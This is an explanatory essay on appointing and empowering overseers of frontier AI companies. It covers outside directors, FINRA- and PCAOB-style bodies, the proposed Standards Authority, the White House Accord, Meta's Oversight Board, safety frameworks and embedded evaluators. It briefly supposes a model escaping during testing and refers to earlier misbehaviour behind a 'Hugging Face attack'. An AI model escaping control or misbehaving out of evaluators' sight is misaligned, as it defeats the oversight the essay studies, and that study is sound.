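- Releasing a model above a stated level of risk requires approval from at least three of the five outside directors. Empty seats don't lower the number.
- Outside directors serve one five-year term, and one term ends each year. Someone who replaces a director early serves out the remainder.
- A director whose term has ended can stay for up to six months.
- Each authority names a reserve a year in advance. If it hasn't filled its seat when the six months are over, the reserve takes it automatically.
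- Each authority signs a contract not to dismiss its director except for misconduct or serious neglect.
- Nobody can change these rules without the consent of four of the five authorities.

Under this design, management needs three approvals to release a risky model, so it has a reason to want the seats filled. An authority that opposed all AI development could leave its seat empty for six months at most, and the other four directors could approve releases in the meantime. Nobody knows a year ahead which model will be under review, so choosing a reserve to influence a particular decision would be difficult.

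If each authority has a 20% chance of capture, the chance that captured directors could approve a dangerous release by themselves is 5.8%, or 12.9% if the authorities face the same pressure half the time. The design is much weaker for other decisions. Replacing the chief executive takes five of the nine votes, so if the stockholders' four directors vote together, one captured outside director is enough to protect him, and the chance of having at least one is 67%. This is deliberate, given what happened at OpenAI in 2023. But it leaves the outside directors with little power over a company that causes harm without releasing anything, for example when a model escapes during testing, so the list of decisions that need their approval would probably have to include large training runs and risky tests.

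The weakest point of this design is the choice of the five authorities. The developer writes its own charter, so its founders would decide which academy and consumer group to invite, and they might sincerely prefer ones that admire the company. If each of the five authorities had a 60% chance of capture, there would be a 68% chance that captured directors controlled releases, and the board would still look unusually independent. A legislature could choose the authorities instead, but companies would then lobby it. At the least, the developer should disclose any money it gives the five authorities and any jobs it offers their leaders before it asks anyone to trust the directors they choose.

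## Who appoints the board of an industry-wide standards body

A careful board can delay its own company's models but not a competitor's, so a delay may lose the company customers without making the public much safer. Several AI companies and US officials have therefore proposed a single standards body that would set safety rules for every frontier developer.

With a shared overseer, more depends on each appointment. Suppose there are five developers, and any overseer has a 20% chance of capture (both figures are invented). If each developer has its own overseer and captures are independent, the chance of at least one capture is 67%, but the chance that all five are captured is only 0.03%. If the developers share one overseer, the chance that none of them has honest oversight is 20%. A shared body is still better if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, because 20% is much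 lower than 67%. But its failure would be harder to notice, since outsiders would have no second overseer to compare it with.

It isn't obvious who should appoint the board of such a body. The developers know the most about the models, but the body would oversee them. The government can make rules binding, but since *Slaughter* the President controls nearly all federal regulators. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) thinks the make-up of the board may be the most consequential choice in the design, yet most people proposing such a body in 2026 have said little about it.

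### From an essay to a Standards Authority

The usual model for an industry-wide standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it and help run it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. In April 2026, Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, suggested a similar body for AI. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published ideas for federal AI rules, and Google's followed the FINRA model.

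The proposal that got the most attention came on 14 July from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. (He stopped running Google's AI efforts in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).) In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a standards body whose board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Developers would at first share their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Most of its funding would probably come from the industry.

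Hassabis doesn't say who would appoint the board, how many seats developers would get or who could dismiss a member. Fortune (2026) presumed that developers would have seats too. The body would set the benchmarks used to classify models as frontier models, so its board would in effect choose which companies it regulated. Thomas would give that decision to a government agency, because established developers could otherwise define frontier models to suit themselves.

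According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release.

A few days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. According to Claims Journal's reprint of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the SEC, and both Wall Street and the AI industry would help set its standards. Companies were frustrated with the government's improvised decisions. In June, the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and it had asked OpenAI to change another before release. The report left open who would pay for the regulator and what the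 SEC would do. The SEC's role may have changed later, because Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes a body that reports to a Treasury official.

The plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same events, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. The White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

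OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They provisionally call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

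### What is known about the Standards Authority

Nearly everything public about the authority comes from anonymous sources in The Information's report, and the plans may have changed since.

| Subject | What the companies reportedly plan | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | A chief executive, a chair and a scientific adviser | Who appoints them and the rest of the board, for how long, and who can dismiss them |
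| Members | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders | How other developers would join, and whether they'd get a vote |
| Work | Standards for outside testing and incident reports, and certification of auditors | Whether it would test models itself |
| Powers | None reported | What would happen to a company that broke a standard |
| Money | None reported | Who would pay, though Hassabis's July proposal relied mostly on industry |

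According to 李, the people considered for the top jobs include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. Leaders with ties to both parties could protect the standards body when the presidency changes hands. But their prominence wouldn't make it independent if the three companies could replace them.

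The pool of experts is so small that one candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, is already on the OpenAI Foundation's board. At the authority, he would help write standards for a company he also oversees. Another candidate, Beth Barnes, founded the AI evaluator METR, which might need the authority's certification to audit developers if the authority covers evaluators.

The founders also risk setting rules that suit themselves. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably avoid the first round of evaluations but could come under the standards later. Some in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to competitors, 李 adds. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That suspicion is reasonable,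 although rival companies can't easily agree on safety limits without some legal protection. A board with seats for smaller developers and people outside the industry would make an exemption easier to defend.

As of early December 2026, the companies have apparently announced neither a launch nor a board.

### The White House Accord

The three companies have also signed an agreement that needs no shared body. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document of one page. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

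1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls and the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports from the internal team and the auditor.

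The company makes all of these appointments. The signatories didn't define an independent auditor, say what the auditor must test, or promise to publish the results. No agency supervises the signatories, and they face no penalties.

At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company will also aim for its board committee to meet by 31 January 2027. These dates can be used to check whether a company has filled the positions, but not how well it has filled them.

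The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks companies should be free to choose their auditors without government licensing. Licensing can be slow and go out of date in a field that changes this quickly, while a specialist auditor can look for flaws in a company's procedures before they cause harm. If an accident happens anyway, the audit would help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake. The commitments are also somewhat more enforceable than they look, because the FTC might act against a company that breaks a public promise.

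Cato's own concerns are that a new developer that never signed wouldn't be bound, that smaller companies had no say, and that nobody has defined "robust" controls or limited what the government can do to a company that falls short. The last seems the most serious. The President can dismiss the FTC's members, so a vague promise gives his administration a lot of freedom to decide which companies to pursue.

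The more basic objection is that auditors have a reason to be lenient with clients they want to keep, as auditors in Gujarat were with the plants that hired them. AI auditors may have better-known reputations to protect than those firms did, but they would also have only a handful of possible clients, so losing one would hurt them more.

The board committees may not correct this. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, Elon Musk controls xAI's parent company, and Google's two founders together hold most of the votes at its parent. The founders can remove "independent" directors they disapprove of, a problem Bebchuk and Hamdani raised about controlled companies in general.

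Certification by the Standards Authority could help if it kept out careless auditors. But if the developers chose the authority's board, they would be choosing the people who decide which auditors they may hire.

### FINRA's governors

Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board by 12 to 10, according to Thomas, even though FINRA is called a self-regulatory body. Public governors have no material business relationship with the industry. Lawfare reports that the SEC requires a majority of directors to be independent of the industry, and that every brokerage firm must join FINRA. A firm therefore can't switch to a more lenient regulator when it dislikes a rule.

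FINRA's member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, with separate seats for small, midsize and large firms. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public ones from candidates proposed by its nominating committee. The public governors, who hold a majority, therefore help choose their own successors, and the industry governors also vote on them. Governors serve three-year terms and can serve two in a row.

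The SEC appoints none of FINRA's governors, though it can remove one for serious misconduct after a hearing. FINRA's rules need its approval, and it hears appeals. This gives the SEC much more influence over what the board does than over who sits on it.

Public governors outnumber industry governors by only two, so if all ten industry governors vote together, they need just two public governors to win. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions worries about "composition drift", in which public members gradually develop conflicts of interest and the board stops putting the public first. The table shows the chance that at least two public governors side with the industry governors, if each independently has the same chance of doing so.

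| Chance that each public governor sides with industry | 10 industry and 12 public governors | 5 industry and 12 public governors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 34% | 3% |
| 20% | 73% | 21% |

Industry governors won't always vote together. Thomas points out that developers want regulators to examine their rivals, and that a given rule costs some companies more than others. These differences should help when the board is investigating one company, but less with a rule that delayed everybody's models, which every developer might oppose. Cutting the industry's seats from ten to five would make the public majority much harder to lose and still leave enough board members who understand the technology.

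### The PCAOB and its disappearing boards

If a government body appointed the board instead, the developers would have less influence over it. The closest American example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom discredited the profession's system for disciplining itself.

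The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members after consulting the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary. Exactly two members must be current or former certified public accountants, which gives the board accounting expertise without giving accountants a majority. Members work full-time and serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year. The SEC could originally remove a member only for good cause, such as deliberately breaking the law or failing, without a reasonable excuse, to enforce it.

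The Free Enterprise Fund, an advocacy group, and a small Nevada accounting firm that the PCAOB had investigated challenged this arrangement. The President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause, and they could dismiss PCAOB members only for cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this double protection left the President with too little control over people who exercised executive power. It struck out the PCAOB members' protection and left the rest of the law in place, including the SEC's power to appoint them.

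The SEC could now dismiss members at will, and the staggered terms stopped meaning much.

| SEC chair | Took office | What happened to the PCAOB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Clayton | May 2017 | The SEC named five new members in December 2017, and they replaced the whole board during 2018 |
| Gary Gensler | April 2021 | The SEC removed the PCAOB's chair in June 2021 and invited applications for all five seats. Four new members had joined by early 2022 |
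| Paul Atkins | April 2025 | The PCAOB's chair left in July 2025 at Atkins's request. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members |

Only one board term ends each year, so a new SEC chair who waited for vacancies would have needed about three years to appoint a majority. Each of these three chairs had named a new majority within nine months.

Some of the changes were made for defensible reasons. By late 2017 some members' terms had run out, and PCAOB employees had leaked confidential inspection plans to the accounting firm KPMG. But two SEC commissioners objected in 2021 that replacing the board with every change of administration would defeat the purpose of staggered terms. Clayton, who oversaw the first replacement, now leads the White House task force on AI.

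A change of members can also change the rules. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted a demanding standard on how audit firms check the quality of their own work. In August 2025, about a month after its chair left, it postponed the standard by a year. The PCAOB said it did so because some firms were having trouble preparing, and that may well be the reason. But an AI developer facing an expensive testing rule could still conclude that it should wait for the next election before spending money to comply.

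The consultation requirement prevented none of this, because the Federal Reserve chair and the Treasury secretary can advise the SEC but can't block its decisions. After *Slaughter*, the President can presumably dismiss the SEC's commissioners too, who can dismiss the PCAOB's members. If Bessent's plan let the SEC appoint an AI board on the same terms, the President could replace that board in two steps without having to show wrongdoing.

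A PCAOB for AI might still be useful. Companies choose their own auditors under the PCAOB, but it inspects the auditors' work and can punish them. Adding a similar inspector to the Accord would probably help, as re-measurement seems to have done in Gujarat, even if developers kept choosing their auditors.

### What a private board can protect

Thomas hopes to avoid the PCAOB's problem by making the AI body a private nonprofit. Only the board could remove one of its members, and their terms would last longer than a President's four years. The President could dismiss the leaders of the agency that supervised the body, but not its board members.

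Whether this works depends on what courts consider private. The PCAOB is also formally a private nonprofit corporation, but both sides in *Free Enterprise Fund* agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. Under *Lebron*, a court would probably reach the same conclusion about an AI body if Congress created it and the government kept permanent authority to appoint its board. If private parties fill most of the seats, as at FINRA, the board has a better chance of staying outside the President's control.

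But a private board faces another limit, because Congress generally can't let private parties regulate other people without close government supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, which would make it a poor model, though no court has held this. Thomas's design has an agency approve every rule, partly to satisfy the supervision requirement.

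The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the remedy undermines the reason for having a private regulator, because every added approval and appeal makes the body slower and more like the agency it was supposed to replace.

Agency supervision also gives the President indirect power over the board's decisions. He couldn't fire a board member for blocking a dangerous model, but he could have the supervising agency reverse the decision, and he could fire the agency's leaders if they refused. A private board therefore protects its members' jobs better than their decisions. Job security is still useful, because a member the President could fire might never vote to block the model. A member with a secure job can also object in public when the agency overrules the board, and outsiders would then know that the release was a political decision.

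Critics also think bodies like FINRA are too hard to hold to account. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier article in the same newspaper that called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state", but supports one for AI because ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow. Speed is a good reason to let such a body draft rules, but a weaker reason to let the industry choose who approves them.

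### Rules for filling the seats

Thomas gives the most complete appointment rule in the writing on AI. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors, so no company would own a seat. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose a candidate for each independent seat, who would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the choice. For the first board, the law would either name the independent governors or set up a committee drawn from industry, government, civil society and politics to select them.

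This shared consent should produce independent governors whom developers take seriously, but it also lets the industry keep independent seats empty. With 10 industry and 12 independent governors, six industry governors could reject every candidate. If independent terms lasted five years and ended at regular intervals, about 2.4 would end each year. After about 15 months, three seats would be empty and industry governors would outnumber independent ones ten to nine.

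The industry might hold back from refusing candidates for independent seats, for fear that the supervising agency would start writing the rules itself. A holdover rule, which keeps members in their seats until successors are appointed, would be safer than relying on that fear. Another simple protection would be to cut the industry's votes whenever independent seats are empty, so that it gained nothing by refusing candidates.

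The agency's veto has a similar problem. A President couldn't remove independent governors under this plan, but his appointees at the agency could veto replacements until they got someone they liked. With long, staggered terms, changing the board this way would take years, which is probably the best protection the plan can offer.

Gadinis starts from accounting standards instead. He thinks AI companies already have most of the internal procedures they need but lack a written standard and independent auditors to check compliance. In his telling, the international standards committee that the accounting profession set up in 1973 was little more than a club, and the SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. In 2001, full-time members with no ties to accounting firms took over, paid by a separate foundation. Since 2009, public authorities have been able to veto appointments but not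 the standards.

That veto is less direct than Gadinis suggests, because it applies only to the IFRS Foundation's trustees, who then choose the people who write the standards. This makes it harder for a government to influence a particular standard by picking who writes it. A President would also control only the American vote among the authorities, although that vote may be enough to block a trustee.

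Like the accounting committee, the Standards Authority may begin as a club whose founders control its board. The accounting committee became independent because the SEC could refuse to accept its rules in the world's largest stock market. An AI authority would need someone with comparable leverage, perhaps a large state, the European Union or a group of insurers, to reject its certificates until its founders gave up control of the board. The accounting reform took 28 years, which would be far too slow at the present rate of progress in AI.

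Nguyen and colleagues focus more on keeping developers' money and influence away from the definition of "safe" than on the board as a whole. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would use only outside money to support the people who write the standards, and would have public-interest institutions do the testing. They compare evaluators who depend on developers' fees to the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

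Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. This would make the body more believable abroad, where people have little reason to trust an American board that American companies pay for. But someone would still have to decide which governments and groups count, and the proposal includes no rule for choosing their representatives. Foreign members might also vote on a model without seeing the most important test results, unless governments agreed to share them. Thomas, writing about foreign companies, notes that foreign nationals can't get the American security clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests.

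### Letting developers choose among several bodies

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorize several private bodies, each with its own standards, instead of a single industry-wide one. A developer could opt in to any of them, and certification would protect it from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. No single board could then impose a bad standard on the whole industry, and the bodies could learn from each other's methods.

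The government would decide which bodies may operate, and each developer would choose its own overseer from among them. Developers could therefore look for a lenient one. If each body has a 20% chance of being lenient, a developer with a choice of three has a 49% chance of finding at least one lenient body, and the most reckless developer has the strongest reason to look. Ball expects this objection and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Those safeguards would have to work quickly, because the model a lenient body approved might already be in public use by the time that body lost its authorization.

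Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which backed a similar bill in California, SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies for renewable three-year periods. Each body would have to submit a plan for controlling serious risks, and the attorney general could withdraw its designation if, for example, it stopped following the plan. Developers with certified models would get a defense against certain claims for injury and property damage.

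California's attorney general is elected separately from the governor and doesn't answer to the President, so *Slaughter* doesn't affect a state system of this kind. This is an advantage over every federal proposal. But one elected official would control all the designations, and donations from a developer or a body seeking a license could create a conflict of interest. The designation also covers the whole organization, so an official who approved a body's plan might have no say when its board members changed.

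The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, required individual auditors of certain AI systems to enroll with a state agency and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. Gadinis wrote in September 2026 that California had "registered the inspectors" the week before, apparently referring to this bill. A register helps outsiders see who is auditing and find out about past complaints, but a developer can still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

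Tam's *United States* reports that Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028, and that several bipartisan proposals in Congress for mandatory audits haven't become law.

The arrangements differ in how much a developer would have to influence before its oversight became lenient:

| Arrangement | What would be enough for lenient oversight |
| --- | --- |
| White House Accord | The developer hires a lenient auditor, and its board committee doesn't object |
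| Ball's plan, or SB 813 as introduced | One authorized body is lenient, and the government is slow to stop it |
| FINRA's board | The industry governors stay together and win over two public governors |
| PCAOB's board | The SEC appoints members who favor the industry |
| Accounting standards model | Most trustees favor the industry, and the public authorities approve them anyway |

The Accord would be the easiest of these for a developer to get around, and it is the only one that all the leading companies have signed. The companies could strengthen it without waiting for Congress. For instance, they could let a panel with no industry majority assign each company's auditor from a list, and pay the auditors from a common fund. Developers would then no longer choose their own auditors, though the companies would still have to agree on who appoints the panel.

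## The powers, information and money an appointed overseer needs

Excellent auditors picked by an independent panel could still approve a dangerous model if nobody showed them the worst test result. To stop a bad release, an overseer has to hear about it in time, see the evidence, understand it, have the authority to act and be willing to use it. If each of these five conditions held 80% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, an honest overseer would stop only about 33% of dangerous releases. Making any one condition certain would raise this to just 41%, so better appointments can't do much without the other conditions.

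### Notice, evidence, advice and time

An overseer that isn't told of a company's plans in advance can only protest afterwards. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an eleven-member ethics board for its police technology. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine members resigned, according to Schuett, Reuel and Carlier in *How to design an AI ethics board*.

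Even if an AI company tells its overseer about a release in advance, the notice may come too late. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. An overseer therefore also needs to be told about large training runs and serious incidents.

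Overseers also need their own access to test results and staff. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents, sometimes without meaning to. Overseers who have to request each document can only request the ones they know exist. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue that whoever controls access can effectively veto outside scrutiny.

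Someone then has to interpret the results. Neither member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee is an AI safety researcher, for example, so they need technical advisers. If the company picks the advisers, they may just repeat management's view. An overseer with money to hire a testing firm or a university team can get a second opinion.

Part-time overseers have little time to read all this. Axon's board had two official meetings a year. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before the release of a frontier model, about as much as GPT-4 had received. They note that rushed certification was one cause of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. An overseer who gets a thousand pages two days before a launch will probably rely on management's summary.

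### Authority, answers, money and protection

An overseer who can only advise depends on the company's goodwill. A contract can give an outside body binding authority, but Schuett and colleagues note that a company that ignored the body would, at worst, be legally liable for breach. If obeying a ruling would cost the company $500 million and breaking the contract would cost $50 million, it would save $450 million by ignoring the ruling. Directors are in a stronger position because their authority is part of how the company makes decisions.

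Powers also do little good if the overseer never uses them. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its broad powers over the bank but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues favor escalating measures that start with questions and warnings, because an overseer whose only option is a complete stop may hesitate to use it.

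Advice carries more weight if the company has to answer it in public. Senior judges in Sweden give a public opinion on whether proposed laws are legally sound. They can't stop a bill, but a government that ignores them has to do so openly. An AI company with no duty to answer publicly could reject a warning without anyone outside knowing there had been one.

The company also shouldn't be able to cut the overseer's budget after an unwelcome decision. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay their assessors. Contributing 0.05% of capital spending would have cost each leading company roughly $10 million to $50 million. Assessors would also rotate between companies so that they didn't become too dependent on one. The fund would remove a company's direct control over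 its assessor's fee, but someone would still have to appoint the people who run the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an industry body to bring the fund's founders together, which would give developers some early influence.

People who report problems need protection, because if speaking up is risky, the overseer will mostly hear from people who think everything is fine. An engineer who finds a serious flaw may keep quiet if the head of research threatens to fire anyone who delays the launch. An overseer could offer a confidential contact outside the engineer's chain of command, though Schuett and his co-authors warn that this is delicate and could make things worse. Outside assessors need protection too. Koivula and Tlaie want a channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliate.

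### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to review decisions about what users may post. The board has more money and authority than most company ethics boards. In 2023, Schuett and his co-authors described it as the only one that could make binding decisions.

Meta funds the board several years ahead through a purpose trust, the same legal form as Anthropic's trust. The trustees, whom Meta appoints, use the money to run a separate company that has contracts with the board's members. In 2023 the board had 22 part-time members and a budget of $20 million a year, about twice what the US government spends on its center for testing frontier AI models. Meta can't stop the members' pay at short notice, but it could decline to provide more money when the existing funding runs out.

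Meta chose the board's first leaders, and a special formation committee appointed the initial members. Anyone can now suggest a candidate. A committee of the board vets candidates' qualifications and backgrounds and proposes new members, whom the trustees appoint. Members serve three-year terms, which can be renewed twice on the committee's recommendation. This process makes the board nearly self-perpetuating, so Meta's early choices could influence its membership for a long time.

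Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up or comes down. The board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta doesn't have to adopt them. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, reports more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

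That is a respectable record, but it's hard to know how much Meta gave up. The quarter it rejected could include most of the expensive recommendations, and adopting one "in part" could mean adopting nearly all of it or almost none. The board shows that a company will accept binding decisions from outsiders when each one, such as a ruling on a single post, has little effect on its business. That is weak evidence that an AI developer would accept them about a model worth billions of dollars. Mistakes are also easier to fix on Facebook, where Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, than with an AI model, which nobody can recall once someone has copied it.

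Meta also decided what the board would oversee. A company can avoid independent oversight, even if it doesn't control the overseers, by keeping its most important decisions outside their remit.

Yoshino and Lemos published their advice to AI companies in July 2026. They want independent bodies with at least:

- funding that the company can't take back
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
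- members from around the world
- published decisions that give reasons
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company changes, and a duty to act
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

They also want overseers to apply standards that the company can't change whenever it likes. The Oversight Board, for instance, uses international human rights law. AI safety has no equally established standard, so an overseer might have to apply the company's own safety framework. If so, the company should at least need the overseer's consent to weaken it.

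Yoshino and Lemos are defending the kind of institution they belong to, and some of their advice has drawbacks. They think an overseer should control its own membership, which would keep the company out but leave nobody else able to correct a poor choice. They also criticize Anthropic's trust for its near-total opacity and one-year terms. Their article credits the trust with a board majority that had lapsed more than six weeks earlier, which lends some support to their complaint about opacity.

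In 2019 Google announced an eight-member external advisory council on AI, which was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. Google's choice of two controversial members led to internal petitions, and another member resigned publicly. Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

Independent funding and a contract might have kept Google's council running, but they would also have kept the disputed members in their seats. First appointments therefore need more care when an overseer's position is more secure. Meta's formation committee seems better than letting a company announce a complete list, because the committee has time to discover objections before anyone takes office.

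### What AI developers put in writing

Ethics boards are only one way to oversee a developer. Many companies have also published safety frameworks that describe who makes decisions about dangerous models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

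The median score for governance was 20%. A company that copied the best commitment on each point from the other frameworks would have scored 75%, so companies could improve a lot without devising new commitments.

| What the framework commits to | OpenAI | Anthropic | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk oversight by a board committee | 90% | 25% | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) |
| An oversight body beyond the board | 0% | 75% | 75% (Anthropic) |
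| People who can challenge management | 50% | 25% | 50% (three companies) |
| Outside audits | 50% | 75% | 90% (G42) |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 25% | 90% | 90% (Anthropic and G42) |
| No interference with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naver, a South Korean internet company, and OpenAI were the only companies to score above 25% on board risk committees. The bar was low because Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks said and couldn't check whether a committee did its job. Naver scored 90% because its framework says that its board or its risk management committee makes the final decision, but it scored only 18% on governance overall. OpenAI's score reflects the formal powers of its Safety and Security Committee.

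A low score can also mislead. OpenAI got 0% for an oversight body beyond the company's board, although a foundation appoints that board. Anthropic's scores are based on a May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates with one of the highest governance scores. Stelling and her co-authors disclose SaferAI's role and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can at least check them.

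The bottom row of the table is probably the most worrying for an appointed overseer. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression. Even a director who read an evaluator's report carefully might not know that the company had removed the most important page.

### Whether published records would expose a captured board

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies start by publishing records of how they make decisions, which any company could do without a new law or its competitors' agreement. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea.

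A company would publish a governance map showing who can stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model or letting AI agents work outside a test environment. The map would also name who can override each of these people and where they must report the override.

A decision register would show how people used these powers. Before acting on an important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. The outcome would be added later. A supervisor could read the whole register, while the public would get a summary naming the person responsible and anyone who overrode a warning, but not the people who objected.

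The company would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents the team had fixed in advance. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months, but the only review team takes six months per review. After two years, the developer would have eight models and four completed reviews. Adding a second team at that point would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't clear it, and the developer would still finish two newer models during each review.

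A governance map could show that a board depends on management, for instance if the chief executive can overrule it, but not that directors with complete legal independence agree with management about everything.

The register is more promising, because it would show how often objections changed a decision. In this reference's opening example, an honest reviewer blocks 17 of every 100 models and a captured one approves them all. An honest reviewer would approve ten models in a row about 16% of the time. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the reviewer was captured would raise it to 87% after ten straight approvals.

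Real records would be harder to interpret. A careful company might fix its models before the board saw them, which would make an honest board look captured. If the company submitted only safe models, the honest reviewer in the example would approve ten in a row about 35% of the time, so ten approvals would raise the estimated probability of capture only to 74%. A captured board could also ask for a few changes that management didn't mind. Outsiders could use the written objections to see whether the board was challenging important decisions or only minor ones, such as the wording of a press release, but the public summary might leave out those details.

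The two numbers are even easier to manipulate. The company would measure both itself until an independent supervisor exists, and it could shorten the review by asking fewer questions. Rosenbacke and his co-authors acknowledge that a review's length does not show how good it is. They propose that the company commit in advance to what a review must complete before the next major step. A board that repeatedly waived this rule would be much easier to criticize than one that had never set it.

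Their longer-term plan includes an independent body of five to seven members to judge what companies publish. The plan reserves seats for people from fields such as safety research, law and investment, and excludes the companies under review. It doesn't specify who would choose the first members.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want this. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't assess by testing only the model. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator,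 so it would benefit from the change.

On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

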